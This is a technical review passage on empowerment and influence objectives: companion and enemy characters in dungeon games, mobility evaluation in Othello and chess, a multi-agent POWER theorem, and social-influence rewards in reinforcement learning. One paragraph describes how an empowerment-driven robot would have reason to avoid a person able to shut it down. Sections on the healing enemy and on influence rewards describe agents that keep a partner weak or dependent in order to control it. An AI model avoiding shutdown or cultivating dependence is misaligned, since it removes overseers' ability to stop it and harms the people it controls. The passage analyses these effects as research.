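Salge and Polani left open how much weight a robot should give to each of its three measures. In a computer game, someone has to choose these weights before the character can act. In 2016, Guckelsberger and colleagues chose them for a companion meant to help the player through a dungeon. In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues used the same method to produce an enemy.

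Game designers usually script such characters by hand. A script that works in one level can fail when someone adds a new kind of trap or gives the character a new weapon. Both studies replaced the script with a calculation, repeated every turn, of what the character and the player would be able to do next.

### One rule and two sets of weights

Both games are small dungeon crawlers. The characters take turns on a floor of square tiles, and the player has to reach a goal tile. Each character has some health points and dies when they run out. On its turn, the computer-controlled character takes the action *a* with the highest value of

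$$\alpha_{\text{own}}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{own}}\mid a] \;+\; \alpha_{\text{influence}}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{influence}}\mid a] \;+\; \alpha_{\text{player}}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}}\mid a]$$

The three ℰ terms, all measured in bits, are the character's own empowerment, its influence over the player, and the player's empowerment. 𝔼 is an average over the character's forecasts, and the researchers set each weight α. The influence term measures influence in the opposite direction from the one Salge and Polani preferred for robots.

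To score one action, the character goes through these steps:

1. It forecasts the situations in which the player might next have to act, and computes the player's empowerment in each.
2. It forecasts what the player might do there, treating every action as equally likely. It then computes its own empowerment and its influence over the player in the situations that follow.
3. It averages each quantity over the forecasts, multiplies the averages by the weights and adds them up.

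The method is called coupled empowerment maximisation if the player's empowerment has a positive weight, and coupled empowerment minimisation if the weight is negative. The two studies used these settings:

| | Companion | Enemy (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own empowerment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight on influence over the player | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the player's empowerment | 0.5 | −0.5 |
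| Horizon | 2 steps | 3 steps |

Besides its own condition, each character senses who else is nearby and where they are, but not their health.

### A companion that protects, follows and makes room

Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the companion three duties: to keep the player able to play, to support the player and stay where it can do so, and to survive so that it can keep helping. They then set up scenes to test whether the rule would produce this behaviour.

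In the opening scene, a monster is about to shoot the player, and the companion is facing the monster. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion scores well by shooting the monster or by stepping into the line of fire to block the bullet. As long as the player's empowerment had a weight above zero, the companion killed the monster whatever the other two weights were, even when the monster was no threat to the companion.

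At first this worked only if the player was close to death. In most games a character with one health point left can walk and shoot as well as ever, so an injury doesn't change the player's calculated empowerment unless it kills within the horizon. A companion looking two steps ahead therefore ignored less serious injuries. The solution was to make a wounded character's actions less reliable. A character with *h* health points out of a maximum of *h*ₘₐₓ succeeds in an action with probability *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ, and otherwise the action has the same effect as standing still. On open ground, a character that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits at full health, 1 bit at half health and 0.5 bits at a quarter. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

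The next scene has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room, because it can do little in the corridor. If only positions count, it can reach just 5 tiles within two moves in a corridor one tile wide, so its own empowerment falls from 3.7 bits on open ground to 2.3. With a weight of 0.2 on its own empowerment, this lowers the score by about 0.28. If nothing else changes, the companion will follow the player into the corridor only if doing so gives it at least 0.9 bits more influence over the player than staying behind. In the actual game, it followed when influence had a weight of 0.3 or more.

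A companion standing right in front of the player takes up a tile the player could have stepped onto, which lowers the player's empowerment. The player obstructs the companion in the same way, so the two empowerment terms push them apart while the influence term pulls them together. The companion settled on the tiles diagonal to the player whenever it could, and either went ahead or followed. Standing in the player's path would also have given it influence, because the player's next position would have depended on whether the companion moved, but the weight on the player's empowerment made it choose the diagonal.

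### Why the companion fled from the player

The companion also tended to stay out of the player's line of fire, and sometimes it seemed to be fleeing from the player. It did this because its forecast treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. If the player can move in four directions, shoot or do nothing, and the shot would kill the companion, then one forecast in six leaves the companion dead, with no empowerment. Its expected own empowerment is therefore about a sixth lower than it would be out of range.

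Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust function", which removes from the forecast any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The companion then stayed within the player's range more readily. The correction is narrow, because the forecast still includes player shots that would only wound the companion and anything the monsters might do. They regard the health adjustment as a shortcut that a longer horizon would make unnecessary, but they consider some assumption of trust strictly necessary for a supportive character.

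The simulated robot in the previous section had the same reason to avoid the person who could shut it down. A trust function would also remove that reason, but by making the robot predict that nobody will ever shut it down. This is harmless in a game, because players rarely want to shoot their companion. But a robot with a stop button would be acting on a false prediction when someone needed to stop it.

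### When the companion gives up its life

In the last scene, monsters threaten the player and the companion at the same time. If the player has enough health to survive the next shot, the companion escapes first and lets the player be injured. It then kills the player's attacker before the attacker can kill the player, and finally deals with its own attacker. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

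The weights explain both choices. If either character dies, the companion presumably loses its influence over the player, so the influence term is the same for both deaths. The companion then compares 0.5 times the player's empowerment with 0.2 times its own. Saving the player scores higher as long as the player would have more than two-fifths as much empowerment as the companion. But an injury removes only part of the player's empowerment, while the companion's death would remove all of its own empowerment and influence.

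This results from the numbers the researchers chose. If a companion gave its own empowerment the same weight as the enemy does, 0.5, it would sacrifice itself only for a player with more empowerment than it had.

### An enemy that blocks, pushes and shoots from far away

The enemy's default weights penalize the player's empowerment exactly as much as they reward the enemy's own. Guckelsberger and colleagues placed the enemy in three settings and changed its abilities between runs without changing the rule.

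In an arena divided by a wall with a narrow gap at each end, the enemy had a ranged weapon. With the default weights, it stayed in its own half, where it had room to move, and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. The paper calls this character an opportunist. The weights were then changed, doubling the penalty on the player's empowerment to −1 and reducing the weight on the enemy's own empowerment to 0.1 according to the text, or 0 according to a figure caption. The enemy now came through a gap and hunted the player down. When the player had the same weapon, the enemy dodged and kept its distance.

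The second setting is a platform surrounded by lava. Each character has four health points and loses one for every turn it spends in the lava. An enemy that could only walk went up to the player and stood in the way. The companion had avoided doing this by standing diagonally from the player. An enemy that could also push pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back until the player died.

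The platform also had a single tile that restored the health of whoever stood on it. When the enemy was close to death, it took this tile, pushing the player off if necessary. The tile was a rivalrous option because only one character could use it at a time. The enemy would have had some reason to take it even without the negative weight on the player's empowerment, which gave it a second reason.

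In the third setting, the player walks along a corridor covered by three arrow turrets. The enemy is in another part of the dungeon, behind a wall, next to three floor tiles that trigger the turrets. The enemy's own empowerment doesn't help it choose a trigger, because hitting the player has no effect on the enemy's sensors at that distance. But the player senses its own health, so the enemy's influence over the player is highest at and around the trigger for whichever turret can currently hit the player. The enemy stepped on the right triggers as the player passed, and waited between two of them when the player was between two turrets. As the player approached an opening in the wall, the enemy left the triggers and attacked directly. When it had only one of its two health points left, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance.

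The turrets show that the influence term rewards being able to affect the player, which doesn't require being nearby. The earlier companion study made the same point about a helper, which might do best to stay at a distant control panel if it could open doors for the player from there.

### The enemy that heals

Guckelsberger and colleagues then let the enemy on the lava platform restore one health point per turn to a player standing next to it, an ability that game designers normally reserve for friendly characters.

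The enemy still pushed the player into the lava, but began to heal it when it was about to die. The lava takes one health point per turn and the healing gives one back, so the player stayed alive, but with too little health to survive the walk back to the platform. With less weight on its own empowerment, the enemy stopped healing the player and let it die.

The player can't get out of the lava on its own, and it will die soon after the enemy stops healing it. The healing helps by any short-term measure, because a barely living player has a little empowerment and a dead one has none, so someone who saw only those turns would mistake the enemy for a companion.

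The researchers explain that the enemy keeps the player just healthy enough for the enemy to control, which raises the enemy's own empowerment while the player's stays low. The characters can't sense each other's health, but the enemy can see where the player is, so some control over the player still counts towards the enemy's own empowerment. The enemy can push a living player around, or remove it from view by letting it die. A corpse presumably offers no such choices.

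The influence term also favors keeping the player alive. When the player has one health point left, healing or not healing decides whether the player survives the next moment, and that choice can be worth up to 1 bit. But the term has a weight of only 0.1. The enemy let the player die once its own empowerment had less weight, so the influence term alone wasn't enough to outweigh the penalty on the player's empowerment.

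Some invented figures show how the balance works. Suppose that, compared with a dead player, a living one gives the enemy 0.4 bits more empowerment of its own and 1 bit more influence. Suppose also that a weak player in the lava has 0.5 bits of empowerment, and a healthy one on the platform has 3. With the default weights, the three outcomes score as follows, relative to a dead player:

| Outcome | Own | Influence | Player's | Total |
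|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player healthy on the platform | +0.20 | +0.10 | −1.50 | −1.20 |
| Player dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player weak in the lava | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

The enemy does best when the player is alive but almost helpless. If the weight on the enemy's own empowerment falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its total with a weak player drops to −0.11, and the player's death becomes the best outcome for the enemy.

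The enemy's abilities affect its behavior as much as its weights do. With the same default weights but no ability to heal, it shot the player dead in the divided arena and let the player burn in the lava. It could only leave the player with options or dead, whereas healing also let it hold the player at the edge of death. Adding a helpful ability to a character that gains from control can therefore make the outcome worse for the player, or at least prolong it.

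This is the clearest demonstration in the empowerment literature of an agent that creates dependence because it is rewarded for control. But the enemy pushed the player into the lava because it was also rewarded for reducing the player's empowerment, so the example doesn't show that a reward for influence is enough to produce this behaviour. Without that second reward, the enemy would have had less reason to weaken the player, but at least as much reason to keep the player alive and within reach.

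### What separates the friend from the foe

Both studies give influence over the player a positive weight, because a character that can't affect the player can neither help nor harm them. The companion's weight on influence is three times the enemy's, so the companion would seem more controlling to anyone who looked only at that weight. Whether a character uses its influence to help or harm the player depends on the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment.

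An ideal experiment would change only that sign, but the two studies also differ in their other weights, the horizon, the dungeon's layout, and what the characters can do there. Still, the behaviour in the simplest case fits the sign well. When both characters come close to the player, the companion leaves the player's path free and the enemy blocks it.

Keeping the player alive is a much weaker sign of friendship, since the companion and the healing enemy both do it. Guckelsberger and colleagues say that a companion with zero weight on the player's empowerment would not "care" about the player, because it would have no access to what the player senses. But the influence term also depends on the player's sensors, and their own map shows high influence in places from which the companion could save the player. So a character with no weight on the player's empowerment could still have a reason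 to protect the player's life, though no comparable reason to protect the player's ability to walk away.

The sign can also be misleading when a restriction is temporary. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016), a theoretical paper, states the rule for any number of agents, with a plus or minus sign in front of the empowerment of each of the others. It distinguishes temporary restrictions, which an agent imposes so that another can learn to overcome them, from permanent ones. For example, a drawing program might challenge an artist by offering only thick brushes, which lowers the artist's empowerment at first but may raise it later.

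A program that maximized the artist's empowerment over a long enough horizon could work this out for itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest a shortcut for when a program and a person create something together, which is to minimize the partner's empowerment, because it may be hard to know how long a restriction should last. That seems risky, because this rule would never lead the program to give back the thin brushes. They also remark that an agent gains some control over another just by influencing the other's empowerment. The companion does this whenever it decides whether to step aside.

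### Staged scenes and a larger test

Most of the evidence in both dungeon studies is qualitative. The researchers designed scenes, let the character act in them and described what it did. In the enemy study they also controlled the player themselves, and they planned to use game-playing programs later to remove any bias this introduced. The scenes show that the rule can produce these behaviours, but not how often it would do so in levels that weren't designed to bring them out.

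The researchers also set the weights by hand. For the companion, they experimented until one set worked in all their scenes, and they warn that the same weights might not suit another game. One alternative they give is to rank the three quantities, with the player's empowerment first. Salge and Polani had found that, for robots, such a ranking leaves the lower-ranked quantities with almost no effect.

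Both characters look only two or three steps ahead, so slower effects can't influence their choices. If the companion kills every monster and the player never learns to fight, that loss doesn't lower the companion's score. The dependence in the lava is captured only because it takes effect within a few turns.

The health adjustment partly makes up for this short-sightedness, but it also affects the results by counting a weak player as one with few options, even when the game's rules would let that player walk normally. This helps the companion treat an injury as a loss, and it also makes the healing enemy's preferred outcome, a player who is alive but weak, score better than it otherwise might. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect that a large enough horizon would capture the long-term effects of lost health without the adjustment, but they don't report a healing run that tests this.

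The characters' forecasts of the player's actions are also crude. An enemy that could fly escaped the player by crossing the lava, and it predicted that the player was as likely to follow it and burn as to stay on the platform. The researchers suggest that a character should instead assume the player tries to maximize their own empowerment. They expect that inferring the player's actual goals would improve the enemy further.

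A later master's thesis advised by Guckelsberger, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, tested the method on a much larger scale. It reports 39,240 runs of a test game on 120 maps, with varying rules and three settings of the character's weights. The player was a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. With the weights meant to produce an enemy, the player scored fewer points than alongside a character that acted at random. Supportive behaviour did not emerge.

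The evidence that the method produces enemies is stronger than the evidence that it produces companions. The thesis result counts against the claim that the method produces helpers in games generally, although the thesis used a different game and its result doesn't change what the companion did in the staged scenes. One possible reason for the difference is that removing a player's options changes the score more reliably than adding options. An enemy that blocks a player stops them from collecting points, whereas new places to go help only if some of them have points.

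## Board-game programs that reduce the opponent's moves

The dungeon enemy lost points for every bit of empowerment the player had. Board-game programs had followed a simpler version of this rule for decades. A mobility evaluation scores a position as the program's mobility (its number of legal moves) minus the opponent's. The program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can get if the opponent also plays well.

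If each of a player's *n* legal moves leads to a different position, the player's one-move empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

### Losing a corner in Othello

In Othello, a player places a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. Those enemy discs then change colour. A player must move if they have a legal move and otherwise passes. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Corners are valuable because a disc there cannot be recaptured and helps make neighbouring discs safe.

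It is White's turn in this invented position, which keeps the counting short. The position couldn't occur in a real game because the four centre squares start full.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | | |
| **2** | | | W | W | B | |
| **3** | | | W | | | |
| **4** | | W | B | W | | |
| **5** | | | | | | |

White can play f2 or c5. Either move captures one disc and leaves seven white discs against one black, so counting discs doesn't help White choose. After f2, Black can play a4, c1 or e4, and none of these lets White take a corner. After c5, Black's only legal move is b2. White then takes the corner at a1, because the black disc on b2 lies between a1 and White's disc on c3.

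After either f2 or c5, White would have one legal move if it could move again. The mobility evaluation therefore scores f2 at 1 − 3 = −2 and c5 at 1 − 1 = 0, so the program plays c5.

### Iago and Logistello

At first, Paul Rosenbloom's Othello program Iago gave each square a fixed value. In June 1980 it lost 43–21 to Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, who made six moves in a row while Iago had no legal move. A later version, which also evaluated mobility, won all eight of its games in a tournament of twenty programs in January 1981. One opponent, The Moor, led 32 discs to 2 after thirty moves but had hardly any moves left. Iago repeatedly left it with only bad moves and won 51–13.

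Iago scored current mobility as

$$1000 \times \frac{p-o}{p+o+2},$$

where *p* and *o* are counts for Iago and its opponent. A square that only one side could play on counted double for that side. Rosenbloom didn't use the plain difference because he thought four moves against one was a bigger advantage than fifteen against eleven. The formula gives about 429 for the first and 143 for the second. Empowerment ranks them the same way, with a lead of 2 bits in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

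Iago also scored the safety of discs, on the edges and elsewhere, and potential mobility, such as the number of empty squares next to the opponent's discs. Halfway through a game, edge safety had nearly five times the weight of current mobility. Iago would therefore give up a mobility advantage for safer edge discs, and mobility alone doesn't explain its victories.

Counting moves also led Iago to overrate its position. In a game against the program Aldaron, Iago had eleven legal moves at move 42, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. Its evaluation had stayed positive until move 40, then fell sharply once its search reached the point where it would have to play a bad move. Iago won 34–30 only because Aldaron made a mistake at move 59.

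Michael Buro's Logistello beat a later world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. Its evaluation came largely from machine learning. In notes accompanying the code, Buro (2002) lists tables of values for patterns of discs along rows, columns and diagonals, with different tables for different stages of the game, and mentions 17 million training positions. These tables can reflect much of what a move count measures, because whether placing a disc captures anything along a line depends only on that line.

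### Mobility in chess and in unfamiliar games

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, counted legal moves in chess games between masters. In 78 games that one side won by move 40, the winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and their lead grew as the game went on.

He then took 380 games in which neither side had won material by move 20. He calculated White's score as wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, and compared it with White's lead in mobility, *M*, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. White's score was roughly 0.086 + 1.658*M*. If *M* is the lead divided by both sides' total moves, then having 33 moves to Black's 27 predicts a score of 0.25 for White, compared with 0.27 for being a pawn ahead.

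Mobility was much less reliable for predicting a single game. If mistaking a win for a draw counts as one error point and mistaking it for a loss counts as two, guessing would give an expected 89 points per hundred games. Using mobility at move 20 reduced the error to 63 points, and adding material reduced it to 55.

In general game playing, a program receives only the rules of a game and has to work out its own evaluation. This tests whether mobility helps in games the programmer didn't have in mind. The program in Clune (2007), *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, estimates the difference in available moves from features of the position, such as the number of each kind of piece. In chess, its whole evaluation came from this estimate. It valued a queen at 0.097, a rook at 0.092, a bishop at 0.042, a knight at 0.039 and a pawn at 0.004. Chess players rank the pieces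 in the same order but value a queen at nearly twice a rook.

With this evaluation, the program averaged 100 points out of 100 against a copy that scored each position as if the game had just ended, which is a very weak way to play chess. In Othello, Clune's program found no stable features that predicted the difference in moves, so it scored only corners and edges, and averaged 75 points to the copy's 25.

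*General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2021) compared simple evaluations in 695 games by playing them against each other in programs that looked two moves ahead. A program that tried to have many legal moves won 57.75% of the time on average, compared with 48.52% for one that scored every position the same and 62.09% for one that tried to have more pieces. Counting only moves with distinct destinations, which is closer to empowerment, made almost no difference (57.59%). Trying to have few moves won only 43.58% of the time on average, but it was the best evaluation in 13 games.

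### Programs that learn their own evaluation

Hand-written mobility terms became more selective before learned evaluations replaced them. *Giraffe* (2015) describes the mobility term in Stockfish, then the strongest chess program. Each piece earned a bonus for the number of squares it could move to, excluding squares controlled by less valuable enemy pieces. A queen, for example, gains little from being able to move to a square where a pawn can take it.

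Stockfish switched to a neural network in version 12. According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict the score that the old evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. The old evaluation included mobility, so the network probably learned some of what the mobility term measured.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a human-written evaluation. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested how well human concepts predicted its judgement of a position at different points in training. Material was the most important predictor at first, and mobility became important only relatively late. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes positions in which AlphaZero played for space instead of winning back material. Slater had found a correlation of 0.83 between control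 of space and mobility, so playing for space often brings mobility too.

This is evidence that AlphaZero's judgements correlate with mobility, but not that mobility causes them. Even if a network does calculate something, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports many puzzles in which the chess network Leela had the winning move in its middle layers but finally chose a different, usually quieter, move.

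### Why restricting the opponent helps

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, anything that worsens the opponent's best reply helps the program. If the program could remove some of the opponent's legal moves, leaving at least one and changing nothing else, it would never be worse off, because the opponent's best remaining move can be no better than their best move before. Removing moves could easily hurt a program that shares a goal with the other player, because they might both need one of the removed moves.

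Having more moves helps even if a program knows nothing about which moves are good. Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, start from an experiment by Beal and Smith in which a chess program scored the positions at the end of its search at random. The program still played better the further ahead it looked. Mobility could explain this. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the opponent picks the lowest of *n*, the expected score is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 if the opponent has one move and about 0.09 if it has ten. If the program picks the highest of *n*, the expected score is *n*/(*n* + 1). The search therefore favours positions where the program has many moves and the opponent has few, even though it isn't programmed to count moves.

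Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing online as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, prove a more general result about competition. They consider a game in which each player privately learns its type, which determines what it wants. Everyone knows the probabilities of the types. The players then each choose one action, independently and without seeing the others' choices. A player's power is the reward it could expect from its best action for each type, averaged over its types, with the other players' strategies held fixed:

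$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

Here *σ* is the full set of strategies, *σ*₋ᵢ is everyone's except player *i*'s, and *f*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected reward, given its type *t*ᵢ and action *a*ᵢ. The game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* for every combination of types and actions. In that case

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \ge c,$$

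and the two sides are equal exactly when *σ* is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof is short. The rewards the players actually expect add up to *c*, and each player's best reward is at least as high as its actual one.

For example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match, and the second wins 1 point if they differ, so *c* is 1. If both always show heads, each has a power of 1, because the first wins and the second could win by switching to tails. If both choose at random, each has a power of 0.5 and the total falls from 2 to 1.

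In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total power shouldn't be higher when everyone plays worse. Turner defended the result, arguing that better play leaves less to exploit. The extra power in the example is each player's chance to profit if the other sticks to a bad strategy. As with the key in the eight-room building, the two players' power is calculated under incompatible assumptions.

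The theorem shows that players who make no mistakes compete for a fixed total, but it measures that total in rewards rather than moves, so ten extra losing moves add nothing to a player's power. It also covers only a single round of simultaneous choices, so applying it to chess would mean treating a complete plan for the game as one action. Stavrianos and Turner left a version for sequential decisions to future work.

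### When fewer moves help the opponent

Taking away the opponent's last legal move has different effects in different games. In Isolation, where squares become unusable as the game goes on, a player who can't move loses. In Othello, that player passes. In chess, a player with no legal moves loses if their king is under attack (checkmate), and otherwise the game is a draw (stalemate).

Suppose Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on c6 and a queen on b1. Moving the queen to b7 is checkmate, and moving it to b6 is stalemate. Either way, Black has no moves, and White would have 23 if it could go again. The mobility evaluation therefore gives the win and the draw the same score, +23. Real programs avoid this mistake by checking whether the game is over before they evaluate a position.

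In zugzwang, a player would be fine if it could pass, but every legal move makes its position worse. With White's king on f5 and pawn on e4, and Black's king on d4 and pawn on e5, each king guards its own pawn and attacks the opponent's, and neither pawn can move. Each side has five legal moves, all with the king, so the mobility score is 0 whoever's turn it is. But whoever has to move loses, because their king must stop guarding its pawn. A harmless pawn move elsewhere on the board would be worth more to that player than all five king moves.

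Black lost the corner in the Othello example for the same reason. Black had only one move, a bad one, and had to play it. With no moves, Black would have passed and kept White out of the corner for the time being. Leaving an opponent one bad move can therefore be better than leaving none, though making the opponent pass can also help, as it did when Inoue played six moves in a row.

Mobility can mislead even in Isolation, where a player who runs out of moves loses. If removed squares have separated the two players, one may have three neighbouring squares that are all dead ends, while the other has a single corridor five squares long. The first player has three moves available to the other's one, but will get stuck first.

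In the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who was ahead in normal play, but doubted that a program should try to maximize it. He compared this to studying the laundry of successful men and deciding that the way to get ahead was to send more shirts to the wash. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before other signs of an advantage. That makes mobility useful for predicting success, but it doesn't answer Turing's doubt about maximizing it. Iago's eleven moves against Aldaron later showed that the number of options is only a proxy for advantage, even in pure competition.

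## Rewards for influencing teammates in cooperative and mixed-motive games

In chess and Othello, anything that hurts the opponent helps the program, but teammates need each other. In a cooperative task, all the agents share one reward, and in a mixed-motive task, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Researchers have rewarded agents in both kinds of task for influencing one another, usually hoping to improve teamwork.

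These rewards differ in what the actor has to affect. Suppose the partner walks toward a door whatever the actor does, and the door opens only while the actor stands on a switch. The actor then doesn't affect the partner's actions, but it does determine whether the partner gets through. It affects the partner's return (the total reward the partner can expect from then on) only if there is a reward behind the door.

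### Influence on the partner's next action

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward effects on other agents' actions. At each step, agent *k* receives its ordinary reward times a weight α, plus an influence reward *c* times a weight β:

$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_t^j\mid a_t^k,s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_t^k}p(a_t^j\mid \tilde a_t^k,s_t^j)\,p(\tilde a_t^k\mid s_t^j)\Big]$$

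The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of partner *j*'s next action, given what *k* actually did and what *j* can observe, *s*. The second gives the same probabilities averaged over every action *k* could have taken, weighted by how likely *k* was to take it. *D*ₖₗ measures how much the two differ, and is 0 if they are identical.

For example, a partner might walk to the orchard 90% of the time if the actor moves and 10% of the time if the actor stands still. If the actor moves 50% of the time, the partner walks there 50% of the time overall, and either choice earns the actor 0.53 bits. If the actor moves only 10% of the time, the partner's overall rate falls to 18%. Moving then earns 1.79 bits and standing still earns 0.04, for an average of 0.21 bits.

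In the long run, the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions under the behaviour they actually follow. The actor therefore has to keep using its influence to earn the reward.

### Apples, a river and five agents

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two mixed-motive games with five agents. Each apple gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and nobody can pick apples while cleaning, so each agent would rather leave the work to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. If agents pick too quickly, the apples stop growing back, but an agent that holds back may just leave more for the others. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

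The influence reward had three versions. In the first, some agents were influencers and moved before the rest, who could see their actions. In the second, every agent could send one symbol per step to all the others, and the influence reward was used only to train the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its influence. It was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions were less accurate for agents it couldn't see.

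The main baseline was A3C, a standard learning algorithm. Other baselines had the same extra information, message channel or prediction task as the influence agents, but no influence reward. Agents with the influence reward generally finished ahead of these too, so the extra equipment doesn't explain the whole gain. The final collective returns were:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
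| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from own predictions | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalizes an agent when its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's. Unlike the influence reward, it requires agents to see each other's rewards. All three versions of the influence reward beat A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games.

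The main results use the best settings from a random search, with five training runs each. In Harvest, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because sustainable harvesting is easier for the group with one fewer picker. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples, and the influence agents still scored higher than their baselines.

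A recording of Cleanup shows one way the influence worked. The group's only influencer moved when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to grow. A teammate that saw the influencer move could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view. When the influencer stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Nobody had programmed this signal, which revealed the location of apples the influencer wanted for itself.

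The best setting for this version of Cleanup also gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. Those agents therefore had a reason to react to the influencer even when reacting didn't get them more apples, so the score of 190 doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer.

### Why an ignorable signal has to be useful

The message version is a better test of whether rewarding influence can make an agent helpful. The listeners' movements were trained only on the game's own rewards, so a listener had no reason to change its movements in response to a message unless the message helped it. In the best Cleanup setting, the senders' choice of messages was trained only on influence, with no weight on the reward for apples, and they still learned to send messages that other agents found worth acting on.

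An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, and found that agents who were influenced more tended to collect more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but settings that help agents learn might raise both influence and reward.

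Repeated play helps keep the sender honest, because listeners stop reacting to a sender that misleads them. The researchers note that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

Even an honest signal is useful only if the partner doesn't already have the information it carries. A partner that can see the whole orchard gains nothing from watching the influencer. The influence reward therefore gives the influencer no reason to improve the partner's view, and could give it a reason to keep the partner dependent on its signals.

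### Influence on the partner's state and on its return

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies cooperative tasks in which agents rarely find the reward by chance. In one task, two agents start in a room whose door opens only while an agent stands on a switch, and the team gets the reward only if both get through. An agent exploring for itself has little reason to stay on the switch.

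Their first reward measures effects on the partner's state changes. With the actor as agent 1 and the partner as agent 2, it is

$$I(S_2';\,S_1,A_1\mid S_2,A_2),$$

the information that the actor's state and action give about the partner's next state, once you know the partner's own state and action. If the partner is pushing at the door and the actor is on the switch half the time, this is 1 bit. The reward used by Jaques and colleagues would be 0 in that case, because the partner pushes either way. The state-based version is close to what this report calls influence over the partner, except that it measures actual influence.

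A harder task has several doors, and only one leads to the room where the team can score. The first reward favours opening any of them. The second compares the return the partner can expect after the actor's behaviour with the return it could expect if the actor's behaviour were averaged out, so it doesn't favour opening doors that lead nowhere useful.

*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) also measures influence through the estimated values of other agents' actions, which are forecasts of their returns. Because returns can rise or fall, a measure based on them can distinguish help from harm, unlike the number of bits an actor controls. But a partner with a higher return doesn't necessarily have more control, since the actor could raise the partner's return by carrying it to the prize in a cart.

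In *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025), an agent rewards its peers for influencing it towards states that are new to it, not for influence alone.

### Potential influence between teammates

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to stop teammates from relying on fixed expectations of each other. Agents that train together may learn what their partners usually do and stop paying attention to what they are doing now. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022), the added reward is

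$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s_t)=\max_{\omega^k} I(A^j_{t+1};\,A^k_t\mid s_t),$$

where ω is a hypothetical way for agent *k* to act. The reward measures potential influence on the partner's next action, so a speaker can send the same message all day without losing the reward, as long as the listener would have reacted to a different one.

The training also adjusts the listener's policy so that its actions reveal which message it received. In effect, the listener is rewarded for the speaker's influence over it, which is the direction of influence Salge and Polani preferred for robots.

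In 2020, van der Heiden and colleagues tested this in a game where a speaker guides a listener to one of six landmarks using only five symbols. Only the speaker can see the obstacles. In a second game, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The baseline, MADDPG, trains each agent using all agents' observations.

| Method | Listener reached target | Agents covered all landmarks | Collisions while covering landmarks |
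|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 40.5% | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Social influence (Jaques and colleagues) | 31.5% | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 61.1% | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | not tested | 95.9% | 13.3% |

With only three landmarks and three symbols, the listener reached the target about as often with transfer empowerment (91.1%) as with MADDPG (92.0%).

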